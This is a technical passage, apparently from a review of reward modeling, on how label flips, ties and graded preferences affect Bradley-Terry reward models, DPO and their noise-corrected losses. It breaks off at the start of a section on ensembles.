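At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds that the policy writes the better output rather than the worse one by nearly 500 million. Label flips at ε = 0.2 shrink the gap to 0.99, which still multiplies the odds by about 19,000, so a policy trained with or without flips will almost never write the worse output. Flips matter more when the gap is small. A gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, but flips shrink it to 0.12, which multiplies them by 3.3.

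Some training methods cancel out a uniform shrinkage in the gaps between scores. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, normally divides scores by their spread among answers to the same prompt, so halving every gap has no effect. However, the division enlarges any errors in the scores along with the real differences.

Shrinkage does the most harm when the learned score is weighed against something fixed. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents to drive fast in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The reward was a weighted sum, and they learned only the weight on progress along the track, using 1,429 comparisons between solo runs. With the standard Bradley-Terry loss, this weight settled at 0.5, half its default value, because large corrections from the pairs the reward model got wrong canceled the smaller corrections from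 the pairs it got right.

The agent trained on this reward averaged 277.7 seconds for its best laps, compared with 276.0 seconds for an agent trained on the default weights. It also left an average of 11 laps unfinished, compared with 5. A loss that largely ignores badly misfitting labels gave progress a weight of 7.0, and the agent trained on that reward recorded a time of 270.7 seconds. The misfits arose because a single adjustable weight couldn't account for every comparison. They weren't due to rater error, since the labels came from lap times.

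### What noise did to trained policies

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how label noise affects language model policies. They generated pairs of summaries and dialogue responses with a 770-million-parameter model, labeled the pairs with a larger reward model, added noise to the labels and trained the policy on them with DPO. They then used the reward model to compare the trained policy's outputs with those of the starting model.

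Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% they could lower it by 20 to 30. The policy still beat its starting point when 45% of labels were wrong, but lost to it at 50%. This fits the sample-size calculation, in which flipping 45% of labels raises the number needed a hundredfold. The researchers had sampled four pairs for every prompt in large datasets, so even heavily corrupted labels held some usable evidence.

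At the same noise rate, random flips did about as much harm as mistakes concentrated on close pairs. But none of the three kinds of noise favored a particular feature such as length, so the result doesn't extend to habits that annotators share. The same reward model also supplied the true labels and judged the outputs, so we can't tell from the win rates whether people would have preferred the new outputs.

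*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flipped label depend on features of the pair, including its length. As the flip rate rose, models trained with DPO and a related method, SimPO, quickly became less accurate on preference pairs and generated worse text.

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, random flips at 20% had a milder effect on DPO. Counting ties as half, the win rate fell from 86.0% to 83.5% for helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% for harmlessness. They also trained separate reward models on different groups of pairs from HH-RLHF, without adding flips, and used each one to train a policy. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with reference responses:

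| Pairs used to train the reward model | Helpfulness: win, tie, loss | Harmlessness: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently low loss | 41%, 38%, 22% | 64%, 18%, 18% |
| All pairs | 32%, 43%, 25% | 40%, 39%, 21% |
| Consistently high loss | 20%, 50%, 30% | 34%, 46%, 20% |
| Fluctuating loss, near-random predictions | 25%, 27%, 47% | 23%, 59%, 18% |

The helpfulness policy trained from the pairs with near-random predictions lost almost twice as often as it won. If those pairs had been plentiful and their labels random, the reward model should have learned almost nothing from them and left the policy roughly where it started. The result suggests that the reward model instead learned habits or coincidences in the labels, but confirming this would also require the starting policy's results against the same references.

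Label noise has a similar effect on robots trained on people's comparisons. When Yang and colleagues flipped some of the labels for four simulated walking tasks, every preference-based method they tested got worse as the flip rate approached 50%. They take this as evidence that noise limited their results on a robot hand. But the labels for the hand contradicted the programmed reward more than half the time, which ordinary noise can't easily explain.

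### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

These experiments don't give a simple rule for predicting a policy's quality from its reward model's accuracy. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, accuracy and text quality fell together. In Wu's experiments, score gaps shrank well before accuracy changed. He tested the effect with best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A separate language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, the corrupted reward models were used to select the best ones, and the clean reward model scored the selected responses.

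The benefit of choosing from more responses shrank as the flip rate rose, and vanished at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of responses, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimization. This would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 is on average higher than the highest of eight. A developer who tracks only the reward model's score would see apparent progress even if the reward model were useless.

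*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores are a good guide to best-of-N sampling, but that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. It recommends that developers adapt the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own training setup. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models didn't produce better policies.

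Raters' habit of favoring long answers illustrates why. Suppose the gaps in quality between answers follow the normal distribution that matches a 63% agreement rate between raters. A reward model that adds 0.41 to the longer answer's reward will misrank about 12% of pairs, all of them close in quality. When the test labels come from raters without the habit, its accuracy will be only about one percentage point lower than a perfect model's. But at β = 0.1, training on its rewards multiplies the odds of the longer of two equally good answers by 57. If the test labels come from raters with the same habit, the biased reward model will even score higher than the perfect one.

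Better handling of noisy labels can improve the policy, at least on safety tests. *CleanRM* (2026) trained policies with GRPO on rewards from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. With a standard reward model, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 on HarmBench and 0.287 on FFT, both safety tests. Every noise-corrected reward model produced higher safety scores, with one reaching 0.727 and 0.432. This evidence about noise is indirect, because a corrected loss may also change other things about the reward model.

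### How optimization enlarges a faint preference

Language models use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than people do. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether human preference labels could be the cause. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020. The base version had no preference training, while the instruction-tuned version had also been through DPO and other training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the tuned version's.

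The researchers then tested whether people prefer texts that contain such words. They had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and counted the overused words in each one. They left out versions with the most notorious words, including "delve". They built 30 pairs from the rest, each made up of two versions of similar length, one with many of the overused words and one with few.

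The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. Each person chose the version they preferred overall in 20 of the pairs. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. People chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

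The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than it looks. The main test gave a highly significant result, but it treated all the ratings as independent when each person gave about 19 of them. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between pairs, was also highly significant, but it tested whether the share differed from zero rather than from 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

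Suppose the preference is real. A share of 52.4% corresponds to a gap of 0.096 on the Bradley-Terry scale, less than a tenth of the discrimination threshold. Under the formula for the best possible policy, training multiplies the odds of the favored version by

(0.524/0.476)^(1/β),

which is 2.6 at β = 0.1 and 6.8 at β = 0.05. If the starting model wrote both versions equally often, the trained policy would write the favored one 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and 87% at β = 0.05. At β = 0.01, the odds would grow almost 15,000-fold. Only at β = 1 would the policy match the raters and write it 52.4% of the time.

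This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of Juzek and Ward, who didn't train a policy on their ratings. It assumes that the reward model learns the preference exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Random flips would weaken the effect, reducing the factor from 2.6 to about 1.8 at ε = 0.2. A shared habit in the same direction would strengthen it.

It's also reasonable to argue that this isn't a problem. The policy has to produce some wording, so it may as well produce the version more people like, even if the majority is slight. This argument is hard to dispute for a single abstract.

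The argument is weaker for a policy that writes millions of texts. Raters judge one pair at a time, so their labels don't record how tired readers become of seeing the same word everywhere. In the study, people chose the favored version 46.6% of the time when it used "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. This could mean people had begun to recognize the word and dislike it, but the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards and say it needs more data.

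The raters may also have different tastes from the readers. Juzek and Ward point out that most of the criticism of "delve" has come from the Global North, while companies often hire their raters in the Global South. They leave open whether developers should intervene, because that depends on whose preferences a language model should reflect.

One proposal would stop the amplification by training a language model to give equal probability to outputs that people can't distinguish between. If raters found two answers equally good, training would push the model to write each of them half the time. Training could also include tasks that call for a random answer, such as picking a whole number from 0 to 99, and reward the model for spreading its picks evenly over many attempts. The KL penalty doesn't equalize probabilities, because it pulls the policy back towards the starting model's probabilities,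 which may be uneven.

The idea is untested. Indifference isn't transitive, so giving each indistinguishable pair equal probabilities could also equalize two outputs that raters can easily tell apart. To avoid this, a developer would have to apply the rule only within separate groups of interchangeable outputs, and finding those groups would take many more labels per pair than most projects collect.

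## Training on ties and graded preferences

Raters call many pairs equal or only slightly different, and many developers discard those pairs. The raters for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, graded each winner on a four-step scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta then merged the top two grades and discarded pairs with lower grades. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2, Alibaba's language model, avoided close pairs by generating several responses to each prompt and training only on the ones that their reward model scored highest and lowest.

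A developer who wants to keep the close pairs can give them less weight, require a smaller gap between the two responses' scores, replace the recorded winner with a probability, or use a model that allows for ties.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(s), where s is the reward model's current score gap, r_chosen − r_rejected. Training widens this gap, and the loss's gradient with respect to s has magnitude 1 − σ(s) whether the rater found the chosen response far better or barely better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three adjustments that developers have made to this loss.

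For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta's developers subtracted a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(s − m).

In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The developers of HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the loss by a weight w of 3, 2 or 1:

loss = −w log σ(s).

A "significantly better" label then counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. Apple's developers turned each grade into a soft label p, a probability that the chosen response really is the better one:

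loss = −p log σ(s) − (1 − p) log σ(−s).

Typical values of p are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four grades.

The table shows the force each loss applies to one "slightly better" pair at three values of the current gap. A negative force narrows the gap. The last row uses the ordered logit model with the cut points from the earlier example, where "slightly better" covers perceived gaps between 1.10 and 2.20.

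| Loss | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1.10 | Gap of 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Weight of 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Cut points at 1.10 and 2.20 | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Only soft labels and cut points can narrow the reward gap between two responses. The loss for a soft label p is lowest when the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62 for Apple's four values. The gap for "slightly better" is therefore exactly at the edge of the indifference band, and the gap for "negligibly better" is inside it.

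The margin pushes even a "slightly better" pair apart harder than the ordinary loss does. It pushes a "significantly better" pair harder still, with a force of 0.87 at a gap of 1.10.

The losses also respond differently when raters disagree. Suppose many raters judge one pair, all say "slightly better", and three in four favor A. The ordinary loss and the weight of 1 both settle at a gap of 1.10, the log-odds of the vote. The margin settles at 1.78 and the soft label at 0.51. On average, a soft label of 0.75 has the same effect as reversing a quarter of the labels at random, so it counts the uncertainty twice if the raters' votes already reflect it.

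### When a soft label is correct

Liu and colleagues work out when a soft label gives the right result. They assign a number to each rater's answer, such as 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "the same" and 1 for "better". They assume only that the average of these numbers over raters equals the share of people who prefer the first response. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was one pound below the true weight.

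Suppose 80% of raters prefer A when they have to choose, so the labels are 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. If raters may declare a tie, the labels could be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%, which also averages 0.8. The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so both sets of labels give the same average loss and, with unlimited data, would produce the same reward model.

With limited data, the forced choices are worse because they vary more around 0.8, with a variance of 0.16 compared with 0.06 for the three-way answers. In this example, one three-way answer is therefore worth about 2.7 forced choices for estimating the share. Answers in steps of 0.25 could lower the variance to 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove the general result using Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a model can fit random noise. Finer labels never raise this complexity, and lower complexity gives a tighter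 limit on how much worse the reward model can do on new pairs than on its training pairs.

The size of the benefit depends on how raters use the scale. A group that never marks a tie can also satisfy the assumption, but its labels are exactly as noisy as forced choices.

Counting a tie as half a vote for each side underestimates how strong the preference is if raters follow either the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson model. For graded preferences, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the grade a definite meaning, but raters must then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, which someone with unusual tastes may do badly.

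To test the theory, Liu and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter reward model estimate the probability that one response in each pair was better. They drew coarser labels from these probabilities and trained small reward models on them. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs:

| Training labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
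| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a single middle answer. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, going all the way from forced choice to exact probabilities gained only about half a point or less. But the simulated labels satisfied the assumption by design, with nearly as little noise as it allows. The experiment confirms that the mathematics applies to real networks, but it doesn't show how much "about equal" labels from people would help.

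### Vote shares and predicted disagreement

If several people have judged each pair, the developer can use the share of votes for A as the soft label instead of choosing a number for each grade. When four of five raters choose A, the label is 0.8. Training on this label gives the same loss as entering the five votes separately and averaging, whereas a majority label of 1 treats the raters as unanimous.

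Vote shares are often extreme when there are only a few raters. If 75% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A 42% of the time, and no finite reward gap fits a label of 1. Adding one imaginary vote to each side changes the label for a unanimous vote of three from 100% to 80%, but it also lowers the average label from 0.75 to 0.65 and the learned gap from 1.10 to 0.62. Raw shares are correct on average, so they work better when the reward model learns from what many pairs have in common, while imaginary votes are more useful when it can memorize each pair.

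Most datasets have only one vote per pair. A developer could collect several votes on a sample of pairs, train a second model to predict how votes would split on any pair, and use that prediction to set the margin. A natural choice of margin is the log-odds of the predicted share of votes for the preferred response, which is 2.94 for a split of 95 to 5 and 0.20 for 55 to 45.

However, any positive margin adds to the force that widens a gap. At a gap of 1.10, the contested pair gets a force of 0.29, compared with 0.25 from the ordinary loss. The margin keeps the scores in contested pairs closer together than those in agreed pairs only by pushing the agreed pairs' scores apart harder. A developer who wants contested pairs to have similar scores would do better to use the predicted share as a soft label, because a label of 0.55 narrows the same gap with a force of 0.20. Neither method will help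 unless the second model can predict disagreement, which the reward models in *Diverging Preferences* could hardly do, even when trained on every rater's label.

### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues put the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models into DPO, so that the loss for a tied pair is the negative logarithm of the tie's probability. Training on a tied pair then moves its two responses towards equal scores. At a score gap of 1.10, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is −0.40 in their Rao-Kupper version and −0.13 in their Davidson version, where a negative value narrows the gap. Ordinary DPO requires one of the two responses to be labelled the winner, and if that response is already ahead by 1.10, the gradient is 0.25, which widens the gap.

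The researchers found no substantial dataset of ties declared by people, so they built their own. They had a language model with seven billion parameters translate each Chinese sentence into English 32 times, then scored the translations with BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference. They used the translations with the highest and lowest scores as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. They did the same with a much smaller French dataset.

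For summaries, they started with pairs in which people had already picked a winner. They trained a model on all of these pairs with DPO, then counted the pair with the smallest score gap on each prompt as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the data, compared with half in the translation datasets.

The next table gives the best score for each method, with the KL divergence from the starting model in brackets. Translation scores are from BLEURT, and summary scores are win rates against human summaries, as judged by another reward model. Where several policies shared the best score, the table uses the one closest to the starting model. It leaves out one Chinese translation policy that scored higher by writing outputs three times as long as the references.

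| Training | Chinese | French | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, with ties | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| Rao-Kupper version, with ties | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson version, with ties | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that ties harm ordinary DPO, while the new versions can use them without that harm and stay closer to the starting model. The Chinese results fit this well, though ties reduce an improvement of more than five points by only half a point. In French, the methods barely differ. Each summary score comes from 256 comparisons and has a standard error of about three points, so the order of the top scores could easily be due to chance. Closer to the starting model, the Rao-Kupper version looks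 better. It won 68.0% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 12.5, while ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs won 63.7% at 10.0 and 62.5% at 26.8.

BLEURT also fails to penalize long, repetitive translations. With β at 1, the French policy trained with the Rao-Kupper version produced translations 1.5 times as long as the references. It scored 85.1 on COMET, another automatic metric, below the starting model's 85.4. At the same β, the policy trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs produced translations of normal length and scored 86.5.

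I find the scores that each policy gave to new ties more informative. For the policy trained only on clear pairs at β = 0.1, the score gap between held-out tied translations averaged near zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2, which is 12 times the discrimination threshold. The standard deviation for the Rao-Kupper version was 1.3. In DPO, a gap of 13.2 at this β means that training has multiplied the odds of one translation over an equally good one by e^132. Discarding ties leaves nothing in the data to keep the scores of equally good responses close together.

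In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied the same Rao-Kupper loss to chatbot responses. They drew sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with ties making up 0% to 30% of each set, and counted a pair as tied if GPT-4 had given both responses the same quality score. In one such pair, both responses correctly describe Ninette de Valois's ballet career and both scored 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset records one as the winner.

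Guo and colleagues report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO with both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also report an advantage on data without ties, where their loss is the same as DPO with a fixed margin of α, so this advantage must come from the margin.

### Learning the cut points from data

The ties in the preceding experiments came from software, but HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, contain human comparisons on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3, with 0 for responses that are about equal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained reward models on both datasets with the ordered logit model, learning the six cut points together with the scores, so the developer doesn't have to choose a margin, weight or probability for each grade. The version that worked best has cut points symmetric around zero, which leaves three to learn.

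Without a further constraint, the cut points can grow without limit. Suppose the reward model has placed every training pair between the correct cut points. Doubling all the scores and cut points keeps each pair between the same cut points but moves it further from the nearest one, while the random error in the model stays the same size. The recorded answers become more probable, so the loss falls, and each further doubling lowers it again. When the researchers trained a model on HelpSteer3 without a constraint, the outer cut points grew throughout training. Adding λ times the sum of the squared cut points to the loss, with λ between 0.1 and 5, prevented this.

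The proof requires a perfect fit to the training labels. Each pair that the model cannot fit adds a loss that grows with the scale, so a few such pairs are enough to stop the scale from growing. This is why the hypothetical rater's answers about planted errors gave a finite tie threshold. A large network can come much closer to a perfect fit by memorizing pairs. On HelpSteer3, the reward model predicted the exact level for about 85% of training pairs and 55% of validation pairs.

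The inner cut points should give the tie threshold in reward units, but the paper only plots them over the course of training and doesn't list their final values. The penalty also shrinks the cut points by an amount that depends on λ, a training setting, so their final values wouldn't describe the raters. Adding pairs with planted errors would give the cut points a fixed unit, as it does for the discrimination threshold.

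On the 448 pairs in HelpSteer2's test set, the symmetric version predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Random guessing among the seven levels would be exactly right 14.3% of the time. The researchers also trained reward models with the margin, weight and soft-label losses, then fitted cut points to the models' scores. These models predicted the exact level on 11% to 16% of pairs and came within one level on 37% to 49%.

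The researchers take this as evidence that the scores and cut points must be learned together. But they fitted the later cut points to the training pairs, on which a model that has memorized its labels produces unusually wide score gaps. Fitting them to fresh pairs would have been a fairer test. A comparison with always guessing "about equal" would also help, since that guess is within one level of the true label whenever the label is −1, 0 or 1.

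### Benchmarks and noise tests

The researchers trained three language models on each dataset and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gives 12 comparisons. The averages below are over the six reward models for each loss:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Comparisons won, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
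| Symmetric cut points | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Asymmetric cut points | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The all-threshold loss applies a penalty for each cut point that the gap is on the wrong side of, without using a probability model. In the paper's printed formula, "about equal" has the same target range as "slightly better" in one direction, which would put this loss at a disadvantage if the code matches the formula.

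Symmetric cut points did best overall, but simpler losses won four of the 12 comparisons. With Mistral 7B, weighting won on RewardBench for both datasets, 80.0% to 77.9% on HelpSteer2 and 75.6% to 74.9% on HelpSteer3. The margin won on RM-Bench when Mistral was trained on HelpSteer3 (62.0% to 60.1%), and soft labels won on RewardBench when Zephyr 7B was trained on HelpSteer2 (80.7% to 76.8%). Every result comes from one random seed, and the main comparison leaves out the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

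The asymmetric version can also represent symmetric cut points, so its lower scores probably come from overfitting or unstable training. Those scores are weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that people's preferences are symmetric.

A separate test with Llama does include the ordinary loss. The model trained with that loss misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, with an average score gap of 3.83 on those pairs. The model trained with symmetric cut points misranked 282, with an average gap of 0.50. The reduction in errors is substantial, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret because the penalty on the cut points also holds down the scores, and the paper doesn't compare the gap on misranked pairs with the typical gap on correctly ranked ones.

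The noise tests corrupted between 25% and 100% of the HelpSteer2 labels. In one test, each corrupted label moved up or down one level at random. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels, and was highest when every label had moved. The paper calls this systematic noise and says the learned cut points compensate for it. But the labels moved in both directions equally often, so the test doesn't simulate a rater who always exaggerates. The moves also never reversed a winner, because a slight preference for A could become a tie but not a preference for B.

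These results may reflect the grades more than the method. If moving every grade by one level doesn't lower accuracy, the exact grade must add little to what the reward model learns about which response is better. The spread of almost four points, with no consistent trend, also suggests that some of the differences between losses in the main comparison are due to chance.

In the other test, which produced the 25% result mentioned earlier, the researchers replaced each corrupted label with a random level. Accuracy on RewardBench fell to 75.7% with half the labels corrupted and 72.2% with three-quarters corrupted. The researchers ran these tests only on the symmetric cut points, so we can't tell whether the simpler losses would be as robust to label noise.

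### Whether to keep the ties

Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. They gave each tie a soft label of 0.5 and again used simulated labels:

| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 1B on RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Training on a dataset of only ties fails because the reward model can fit it perfectly by giving every response the same score. Otherwise, the share of ties made little difference to accuracy, even though only 8,192 pairs had a winner when 75% were ties. The ties may have made up for the missing winners, or 8,192 pairs with a winner may have been enough by themselves. Training on those 8,192 pairs alone would distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

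The ties improved the predicted probabilities. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the loss measured against the larger model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.69.

Liu and colleagues object to the Rao-Kupper model because it adds a threshold that developers have to tune, handles only three answers, and predicts ties, which a reward model doesn't need to do. *Beyond Binary Preferences* largely addresses the first two objections by learning the cut points. Soft labels also require a number for every grade. Liu and colleagues used 0.8 for the milder preference in their experiment but 0.75 in their proposed instructions to raters.

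Discarding ties is reasonable when a developer uses a loss that needs a winner in each pair, cares only about which response scores higher, and can easily generate clearer pairs. Best-of-N sampling, for example, depends only on the order of the scores. If the raters follow the Rao-Kupper model, discarding ties will exaggerate the gaps between scores, but this doesn't matter much if nobody uses the size of the gaps.

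The case for keeping ties is stronger when the size of reward gaps between responses matters, as in DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because a large accidental gap between two equally good responses can change the policy a great deal. But the loss must treat the ties as ties, and the raters must have meant them. If raters save time by pressing "about equal" on 20% of pairs without reading them, and those answers count as half a vote for each side, the learned gaps shrink as they would at a flip rate of 0.1. A pair that divides raters into two groups with firm, opposite preferences also shouldn't count as a tie, unless the developer accepts a score that matches neither group's opinion.

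None of these experiments compared reward models trained with and without the pairs that human raters declared ties. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref already contain those labels, so the comparison would require no new raters.

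## Correcting, weighting or removing doubtful labels

The losses for ties and graded answers treat each rater's answer as accurate. A developer who thinks some answers are wrong can correct the loss for the expected number of errors, give suspect labels less weight, or remove them.

### A loss that cancels random flips

Random label flips shrink the score gaps a reward model learns. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) cancels this effect with a new loss whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the label the rater intended.

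Two equations define the new loss. Let L(A, B) = −log σ(s) be the ordinary loss for a label that favors A over B, where s is A's lead in score, and let ℓ be the new loss. If the rater meant to choose A, the dataset records A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the new loss has to satisfy

(1 − ε) ℓ(A, B) + ε ℓ(B, A) = L(A, B).

If the rater meant to choose B, it has to satisfy

ε ℓ(A, B) + (1 − ε) ℓ(B, A) = L(B, A).

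Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes ℓ(B, A) and leaves (1 − 2ε) ℓ(A, B) on the left. For a recorded winner w and a recorded loser l, the loss is therefore

ℓ(w, l) = ((1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)) / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the rater meant to choose A, the reward model scores A 1.10 higher than B, and the flip rate is 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.29 for a label favoring A and 1.39 for a label favoring B. The corrected losses are −0.08 and 1.75. Since four labels in five favor A on average, the expected corrected loss is 0.29, the same as the ordinary loss for the label the rater intended.

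The average stays correct at any flip rate below 0.5, but the two losses move further apart as the rate rises. Their variance is ε(1 − ε)s²/(1 − 2ε)², which grows without limit as ε nears 0.5. In the next table, the gap stays at 1.10, and the last column applies the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² from the earlier sample-size calculation. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for their loss with a simple class of policies.

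| Flip rate | Loss, correct label | Loss, reversed label | Standard deviation | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.52 | 0.41 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | −0.08 | 1.75 | 0.73 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | −0.54 | 2.21 | 1.26 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | −1.91 | 3.58 | 2.69 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | −4.66 | 6.33 | 5.47 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | −26.6 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 2,500 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that skipping the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and doesn't change the best-fitting policy. But the average of the undivided loss shrinks to zero as ε nears 0.5, so the developer still needs far more data.

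The correction also depends on knowing the flip rate. If the true rate is ε and the developer assumes ε′, a reward model with plenty of data learns the true preference margin multiplied by (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′). Assuming 0.2 when the true rate is 0.1 turns a 75% preference into 83%. Assuming 0.4 when there are no flips turns a real 60–40 split in taste into a 100% preference, because the loss treats the minority's votes as labeling errors.

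Catch trials provide a direct estimate of ε, but one estimate fits the whole dataset only if every rater makes mistakes equally often on every pair. If careless raters labeled some batches and careful raters labeled others, a single ε corrects the careless raters' labels too little and the careful raters' labels too much.

### Why label smoothing doesn't remove the bias

Label smoothing looks similar but has a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus sign, and it needs no division:

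(1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w).

Training with a soft label of 1 − ε for every recorded winner stops the reward model from becoming very confident. But flipped labels have already shrunk the learned margins once, and the soft label shrinks them by a further factor of 1 − 2ε.

A third option is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for raters who sometimes answer at random. It keeps the scores unchanged but replaces the predicted probability of the recorded label, σ(s), with (1 − 2ε)σ(s) + ε. The next table compares the losses at ε = 0.2. The middle columns show how strongly one label widens the gap in favor of its recorded winner, and the last column shows the gap a model learns under each loss, with enough labels, for a pair with a true gap of 1.10.

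| Loss | Recorded winner behind by 4 | Level | Recorded winner ahead by 4 | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 | 0.36 |
| Corrected loss | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| Random-answer formula | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.10 |

With enough data, the random-answer formula's loss has its minimum at the right gap, which is what matters for training. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this formula is also biased, and the average value of its loss does differ from the clean loss. A label that badly contradicts the scores has almost no effect under this formula, but it has a larger effect under the corrected loss than under the ordinary loss.

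The corrected loss is also risky when a network can memorize individual labels. Its force never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 in this example, so training keeps widening the gap for a pair with one label, even if that label is wrong. The theory avoids this by assuming that the policy's parameters are bounded. Label smoothing would stop widening the gap at 1.39. Although label smoothing is biased, it may therefore do less harm than the unbiased corrected loss when each pair has one label and training runs for a long time.

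### Tests of the corrected loss

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their method on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, completed the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for positive reviews. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels.

After 1,000 steps, DPO with the corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88, and label smoothing lowered this to 0.83. When the researchers instead trained a separate reward model and then a policy, the ordinary loss scored 0.78, label smoothing raised this to 0.87, and the corrected loss scored 0.94.

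This experiment suits the method unusually well because the flips were random, the researchers knew the flip rate, and they had removed the closest pairs, where real raters make most of their mistakes.

They also trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF labels as collected, without adding flips. Nobody knows the flip rate there, so they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best. The table shows how much each method improved the starting policy's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by other language models:

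| Loss | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Corrected loss, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The corrected loss did best with both models, but the paper gives no margins of error for these results. The corrected loss also pushes the two responses in each pair apart harder than ordinary DPO does, so some of the gain may come from stronger training rather than canceling errors. Testing ordinary DPO with several values of β and several learning rates would help separate these two explanations.

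### Finding suspect labels with an ensemble

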